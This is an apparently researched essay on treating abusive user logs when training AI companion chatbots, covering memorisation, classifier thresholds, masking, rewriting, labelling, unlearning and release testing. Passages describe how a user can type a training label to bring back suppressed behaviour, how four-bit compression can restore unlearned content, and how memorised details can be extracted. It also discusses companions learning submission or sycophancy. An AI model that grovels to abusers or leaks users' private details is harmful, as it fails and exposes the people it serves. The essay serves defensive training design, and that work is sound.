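A typical guess scores about 1, and a code ranked first gets the maximum score, 13.29. The median score reached that maximum by 16 repetitions when the code had appeared only in the reply. It stayed below 1.2 even after 64 repetitions when the code had also appeared in the user's message, because the model had learned to copy it from there instead of memorizing it.

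Companion logs can easily lead a model to memorise real names. If the companion, Mia, mentions Karen, and the training example leaves out the stored memory that supplied the name, the model can predict "Karen" only by memorising it. The company should therefore pick one invented name per conversation and use it in place of the real one everywhere in the log, including the companion's replies and any stored memories.

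Leaving real names in the user's messages isn't safe either. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on German hospital records in which patients' names appeared only in the input. Given the text just before a name and the name's first letter, the model completed an average of 46 names. With differential privacy, a method that adds noise to training and limits the influence of any one example, it completed 27. Szep and colleagues say this reduction of about 40% leaves substantial room for improvement. But the model had completed 25 names before it was trained on the records, so many of the remaining 27 were probably guesses.

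*TRAP* (2026) reports that models memorise more when developers train them for too long, use small datasets or high learning rates, or include a few unusual records among many easy ones. Abusive logs in a mostly friendly collection fit that last description. The company should at least stop training once the model no longer improves on conversations it hasn't seen.

### Sorting the conversations

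Each conversation needs one label for what the user did and another for how the companion replied. The user may have lost his temper, degraded the companion for an hour, written fiction, rehearsed a confrontation or tested the model. The companion may have fixed a mistake, objected calmly, submitted, pleaded or returned the insult. The labels are separate because a vile message can get an excellent reply worth keeping, and a mild complaint can get a grovelling one. Labellers need to see the whole conversation to recognise a story or a rehearsal.

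It also helps to look at a user's other messages. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied how to learn from a mixture of helpful users and "trolls" who give false feedback. They used 200 examples, about ten per user, to train a classifier to recognise unsafe messages. Half the users were simulated trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

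Without filtering, the classifier was wrong on 31% of a clean test set. Removing individual examples with suspicious labels reduced this to 19%. Also removing every example from the least reliable users reduced it to 12%, close to the 8% that perfect removal would have achieved. Ju and colleagues also tried a similar method on 527 messages from real conversations, and again it found more trolls when it took each user's other messages into account.

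Their methods failed against users who sent only subtly unsafe messages and marked them all safe, with an error rate of 28% for the combined method and 21% without filtering. A habitual abuser who gives a thumbs-up to every grovelling reply would be a similar problem. A company should ignore approval from users with a record of sustained abuse and have people judge a sample of the replies instead. It can link a user's conversations without revealing the account by replacing the account number with a random code and destroying the code after sorting.

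### Where to set the classifier's threshold

Staff can't read a million messages, so a classifier has to sort most of them. On the imaginary platform used earlier, 30,000 of 1,000,000 messages are abusive. Deleting everything the classifier flags would remove 27,000 of those, along with 19,400 harmless messages. Of the 953,600 messages left, 3,000 would be abusive, or 0.31%.

The company can raise or lower the classifier's threshold, the score above which it flags a message. The stricter and looser settings below are invented, but the trade-off between them is typical.

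| Threshold | Abusive messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Share of flags that are right | Abuse left after deleting flagged messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 29,400 | 97,000 | 23% | 600 of 873,600 (0.07%) |
| Middle | 27,000 | 19,400 | 58% | 3,000 of 953,600 (0.31%) |
| High | 18,000 | 970 | 95% | 12,000 of 981,030 (1.22%) |

The low threshold works for excluding messages from training if the company has plenty of logs, since it can spare some harmless messages more easily than it can undo training on abuse. The same threshold would be a bad way to collect examples for training an abuse detector. More than three-quarters of the examples marked "abuse" would be harmless, and the new detector would learn to repeat the old one's mistakes. To train the detector, the company should use the high threshold and have people label a sample of the messages with middling scores, so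 that the detector doesn't learn only from blatant abuse.

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, used two very different toxicity thresholds for a similar reason. They masked any sentence scoring above 0.0001, because masking a harmless sentence does little damage. When they instead penalised the model for predicting toxic text, they used a threshold of 0.99, because also penalising doubtful sentences made the model slightly worse.

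A rule that discards a whole conversation after one flag needs a higher threshold than a rule that discards single messages. If the classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages at random, a harmless conversation with 20 user messages has a 33% chance of at least one flag. At the low threshold, which flags 10% of harmless messages, the chance is 88%.

### Six treatments

The company can apply different treatments to different logs, and can combine some of them.

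| Treatment | Benefit | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude the whole log | The model can't memorise or imitate any of it | Good replies go too | The model handles abuse badly because it has seen so little |
| Remove the abusive messages | The rest of the conversation stays | Replies lose their context | The companion learns to apologise or plead for no reason |
| Mask the user's side | The model reads insults without practising them | Someone must still check the companion's replies | The companion learns to submit |
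| Rewrite the companion's reply | The model practises the answer the company wants | Writing and checking take work | The companion gives everyone the same stock answer |
| Label the text | The model can learn from all of it and tell abuse apart | Wrong labels teach the wrong lesson | A user types the label and brings the bad behaviour back |
| Keep the log only to train an abuse detector | The companion model never trains on it | People must label examples carefully | The detector flags fiction and victims' accounts |

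Removing only the abusive messages is usually the worst choice. It leaves the companion's plea with no visible reason, and it can create the pattern that Schwarzschild and colleagues warn about, in which the company deletes a detail from the user's message but the reply still contains it.

### What exclusion loses

Excluding all harmful text from the training data can leave a model less safe. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of a web corpus. They gave each model safety training and then ordinary maths training, which tends to weaken safety. They then measured how often each model complied with harmful requests.

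| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text, plus harmful text rewritten with explanations | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus lessons on why the behaviour is harmful | 20.0% |

Maini and colleagues conclude that the model trained only on safe text had never learned how to respond to anything unsafe. This suggests that a company that excludes abusive logs should replace them with examples of good responses. But the test used harmful requests, not insults, so it doesn't show that a companion trained without abusive logs would submit to abuse.

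Filters also remove mentions of some groups more than others. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven filters to web pages and counted the mentions of well-known people that each removed. One common word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. The toxicity classifiers removed less, but most also removed mentions of women at a higher rate. Part of the gap came from the list's focus on sexual words, since among Western women, the filters removed mentions of pornographic actors most.

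The pattern was less consistent for people from formerly colonised countries and ethnic minorities, who lost more mentions than Western people under one word list and fewer under the other. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite an earlier study of C4, a large web corpus, which found that filtering was associated with fewer mentions of groups that face discrimination. The filters also differed in what they flagged as harmful, with one classifier flagging only 36% of the sentences that another flagged.

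These studies looked at text about people without considering who wrote it, and they didn't examine victims of abuse. But a survivor who tells her companion what her husband called her has to repeat his words, and a filter based on a word list can't distinguish her account from abuse. If the company deletes such logs, the companion will have fewer examples of how to comfort her. The company should therefore have people read a random sample of the removed logs and count how many were victims' accounts.

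### Masking and rewriting

Wang and colleagues tested masking by continuing the pretraining of a small model, OLMo 1B, on text that included about 5% Reddit posts that had failed a toxicity filter. Training with the toxic sentences masked made the model better at recognising toxicity without making its own writing more toxic. It also recognised toxicity better than a model trained on the same posts without masking. Training only on the harmless sentences from those posts didn't help, so the improvement depended on including the toxic sentences.

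The company also has to mask or rewrite the bad replies in a companion's fine-tuning data, and it should choose them individually. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) gives examples in which masking the first few words of every reply hid words that the answer depended on.

The closest test of these choices on real chatbot logs comes from BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that Meta opened to American adults in August 2022. According to *BlenderBot 3* (2022), Meta planned from the start to learn from the public's conversations in large batches instead of live. Xu, Ju and colleagues analysed 227,637 of those conversations in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023). In about a quarter of them, a safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of the messages.

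The researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter version in several ways. A second model, trained on people's ratings, classified 83.3% of the original chatbot's replies as good. After training on all the users' messages, the figure fell to 79.0%. Training on all the chatbot's own replies raised it only to 84.2%, but training towards the good replies and away from the bad ones raised it to 90.4%. The same model had also selected the good replies used for training, so these scores may overstate how well the method works. Human raters did prefer the full-size version, rating 94.4% of its replies as good compared with 85.3% for its predecessor, but only in conversations that were safe to begin with.

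Xu and colleagues also replaced unsafe replies with safe ones, which is close to rewriting Mia's plea. The results show how this can go wrong:

| Training added to the chatbot | Good replies overall | Safe replies in the most hostile conversations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 59.8% |
| Penalties for unsafe replies | 71.3% | 64.8% |
| One stock safe reply | 39.7% | 99.4% |
| Varied safe replies that named the topic | 87.7% | 99.4% |
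| Varied safe replies, plus penalties for using them in safe conversations | 90.4% | 99.6% |

When the chatbot was trained only with penalties, it didn't learn what to say in place of the penalized replies, and it often became incoherent. When it was trained to give a single stock reply instead, it changed the subject even when nothing was wrong. A companion trained on thousands of copies of "Don't talk to me like that" might say it to someone who swears about a broken washing machine. The training data should include varied objections, as well as conversations in which a user swears harmlessly and the companion doesn't object.

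Rewriting also causes a problem in long conversations. If Mia's plea becomes a calm question about the manager's name, Daniel's next message still answers the plea, so the company should end the training example at the rewritten reply.

### Labelling abuse

Labelling works best when it begins in pretraining. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used a toxicity classifier to put a "good" or "bad" marker before every sentence in a corpus of 3.32 billion tokens. A model with 124 million parameters then learned what tends to follow each marker:

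p(next piece of text | earlier text, marker)

The researchers always supplied the "good" marker when people used the model. Its writing had an average toxicity of 0.0011 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0141 for an ordinary model. Labelling also reduced toxicity more than filtering did, and more than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning with the same labels. The model was tiny, and the researchers used the same classifier to assign the labels and to measure the toxicity of the results.

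Maini and colleagues found a similar advantage in a larger model. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell to about 8% when they marked harmful passages during pretraining, in addition to making the other changes to the text. It was about 30% when they added the markers only during fine-tuning. Most companion companies fine-tune a model that somebody else pretrained, so they can use only the less effective method.

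*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a newer form of labelling, designed for fine-tuning. Developers add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and leave it out when people use the model. For companion logs, the instruction might be "Submit to whatever the user says." The submission can then become tied to the instruction instead of becoming a general habit. The paper suggests using the wording that best produces the behaviour before training. A separate 2025 paper with the same main title found that adding a single system prompt could reduce unwanted side effects of fine-tuning. Neither paper tested submission to abuse.

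*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) points out that because the instruction is ordinary English, a user can type something similar and bring the behaviour back. Its solution is to train with an invented token that the company removes from the finished model, so no user can type it. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a related method for dangerous biological knowledge. The model trains on hazardous answers with a special marker before them and on refusals without it, and nobody supplies the marker when the model is in use. A companion company could pair each insult with a marked grovelling reply and an unmarked calm one, but a company that already has the calm reply could train on that alone.

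### Keeping logs for a detector

A company can train a detector on abusive messages without teaching the companion to imitate them. After Xu and colleagues retrained their safety classifier with labelled BlenderBot messages, its F1 score on that chatbot's data rose from 51 to 98 out of 100. The old score looks unusually bad because the old classifier had already screened the chatbot's replies, so the unsafe ones that remained were those it had missed. On another collection of deliberately subtle abuse, retraining lowered the score from 86 to 79. Real logs helped with the platform they came from, but a company that retrains its detector should check that it hasn't become worse at detecting other kinds of abuse.

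### Why unlearning is a poor fallback

A company might hope to fix mistakes later through unlearning, which means adjusting a trained model to remove the influence of chosen data. *Position* (2026), a paper on the term "machine unlearning", argues that claims of unlearning require showing that the adjusted model behaves almost exactly like one retrained without the data. A model that refuses to repeat a log may still contain it.

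A model that seems to have forgotten something can sometimes recover it when a company compresses the model to make it cheaper to run. According to *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026), many unlearning methods change the model's weights so slightly that rounding them to four bits can erase the change. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) cites evidence that compression can partly restore forgotten content.

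Newer unlearning methods do better. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that after four-bit compression, a model's score for repeating forgotten news articles word for word rose by 4.69 points, but only to 5.79. That score hardly changed for books. However, the model's score for knowing facts from the news articles rose by 9.43 points to 28.80, which would be worrying if the facts were about a private person, such as a user's ex-wife.

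Removing some records can also make others easier to identify as training data. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) cites a study that found this after removing the records an attacker could most easily identify. A company that fine-tunes should keep a copy of the model from before it added any logs. If a user later withdraws consent or a court orders deletion, the company can retrain from that copy without the log, which costs far less than repeating the pretraining.

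### Testing the finished model

To tell what the logs did, the company needs to compare the model trained on them with one that starts from the same copy and gets the same amount of training, with ordinary conversations in place of the abusive logs. It should train each version several times, because results vary. In Szep and colleagues' ordinary fine-tuning runs, the number of completed names averaged 46, with a standard deviation of 26.

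| Question | Test | Result that should stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Does the companion submit to abuse? | Simulated users insult it for 20 turns, outside any story | The company can't rule out a rise of more than 2 percentage points over the comparison model |
| Does it return abuse? | Simulated users insult it and try to provoke it | It threatens a user, or insults users more often than the comparison model |
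| Does it mistake a victim's account for abuse? | Survivors' accounts and rehearsals that repeat an abuser's words | It scolds the survivor or ends the conversation more often than the comparison model, or in more than 1% of cases |
| Does it reveal log text? | The tester types the start of a log and lets the model continue | It gives a real person's private details that the comparison model doesn't |

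The limits of 2 points and 1% are judgment calls, and a company could defend stricter ones. If the comparison model also grovels or threatens people, the logs aren't the cause, but the company still shouldn't release either model.

Small tests can't reliably show whether a model stays within a 2-point limit. Suppose the comparison model submits in 5% of its conversations and the new model in 8%. With 300 conversations each, the margin of error is about 4 points, so the 3-point difference could be due to chance. With 1,000 each, the margin is about 2.2 points and the rise is probably real. If both models truly submit 5% of the time, the company needs about 1,900 conversations per model for an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of more than 2 points. Simulated users make that many conversations affordable, though people should check a sample of the verdicts.

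The simulated users should use several companion names and personas, and some should write in the style of the logs, because fine-tuned models can misbehave only when a conversation resembles their training data. The company should also ask the companion about quarrels with a partner and about stopping medication, to see whether training on submissive replies has made it too quick to agree with polite users.

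The company can test for leaks by planting invented codes in some logs and later trying to recover them. Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend testing with the code visible, hidden and replaced by another, to tell whether the model copied the code or memorized it. They also found that, in one small model, moving eight appearances of a code from early to late in training raised its median exposure from 3.26 to 6.80. Planting additional codes could raise it too. The company should therefore spread the codes through the training data and not treat a good result as proof that real details are safe. Even if 3,000 attempts to extract a real detail all fail, the true success rate could be as high as 0.1%.

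The company should test the exact version it will release, after any compression, and test again after each update. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes how fine-tuning ChatGPT on new data caused it to output pieces of *New York Times* articles that it had memorised in earlier training. In principle, a later update about recipes could cause a model to output parts of a companion log in the same way.

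Finally, the company should record which logs went into which model, the consent and terms that applied to each log, the treatments, the classifier's version and thresholds, and the test results. Maini and colleagues propose publishing a "data safety report card" with each dataset, showing the distribution of its safety scores and how often different kinds of harmful text appear. A companion company could publish such a card without revealing any conversation.

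### A recommended default

A company that fine-tunes another developer's model should keep logs of sustained abuse out of the companion's training. It should have people label a small sample of logs from users who agreed, and use it only to train and test an abuse detector. To teach the companion how to respond, the company should write a few thousand varied exchanges and mask the user's side during training. These exchanges should include fiction, harmless swearing and survivors' accounts, which call for a different response than abuse does.

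Ordinary frustration can stay in the training data. In Daniel's log, the company would replace his manager's name in both his messages and Mia's, and mask his insult. It would change Mia's plea to "Let me fix that. What is your manager's name?" and end the example there. It would ignore his thumbs-up because he gave it to the original plea.

This default provides most of the benefits of abusive logs, better recognition of abuse and practice in answering it, without training the companion on thousands of degrading conversations. It is also safer when something goes wrong. The company can replace written exchanges that turn out to be unrealistic, but a model that has memorised a private detail from the logs, such as where a user's ex-wife works, may reveal it to a stranger before anyone notices.

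The strongest case for keeping the abusive logs is that invented abuse differs from real abuse. Company writers may not think of the slow, affectionate cruelty that a user develops over months, and a companion trained only on their examples could submit to it. Wang, Maini and their colleagues' findings support this view, since their models did better when trained on real harmful text or careful rewritings of it. The argument is strongest for a company that pretrains its own model, because it can mask or label the abuse from the start and spread it thinly through a huge corpus. Such a company should train one model on masked abusive logs and another only on exchanges its writers produced, then test both on real abuse that neither has seen. If the model trained on the logs responds better and passes the leak test, the company should use the logs.
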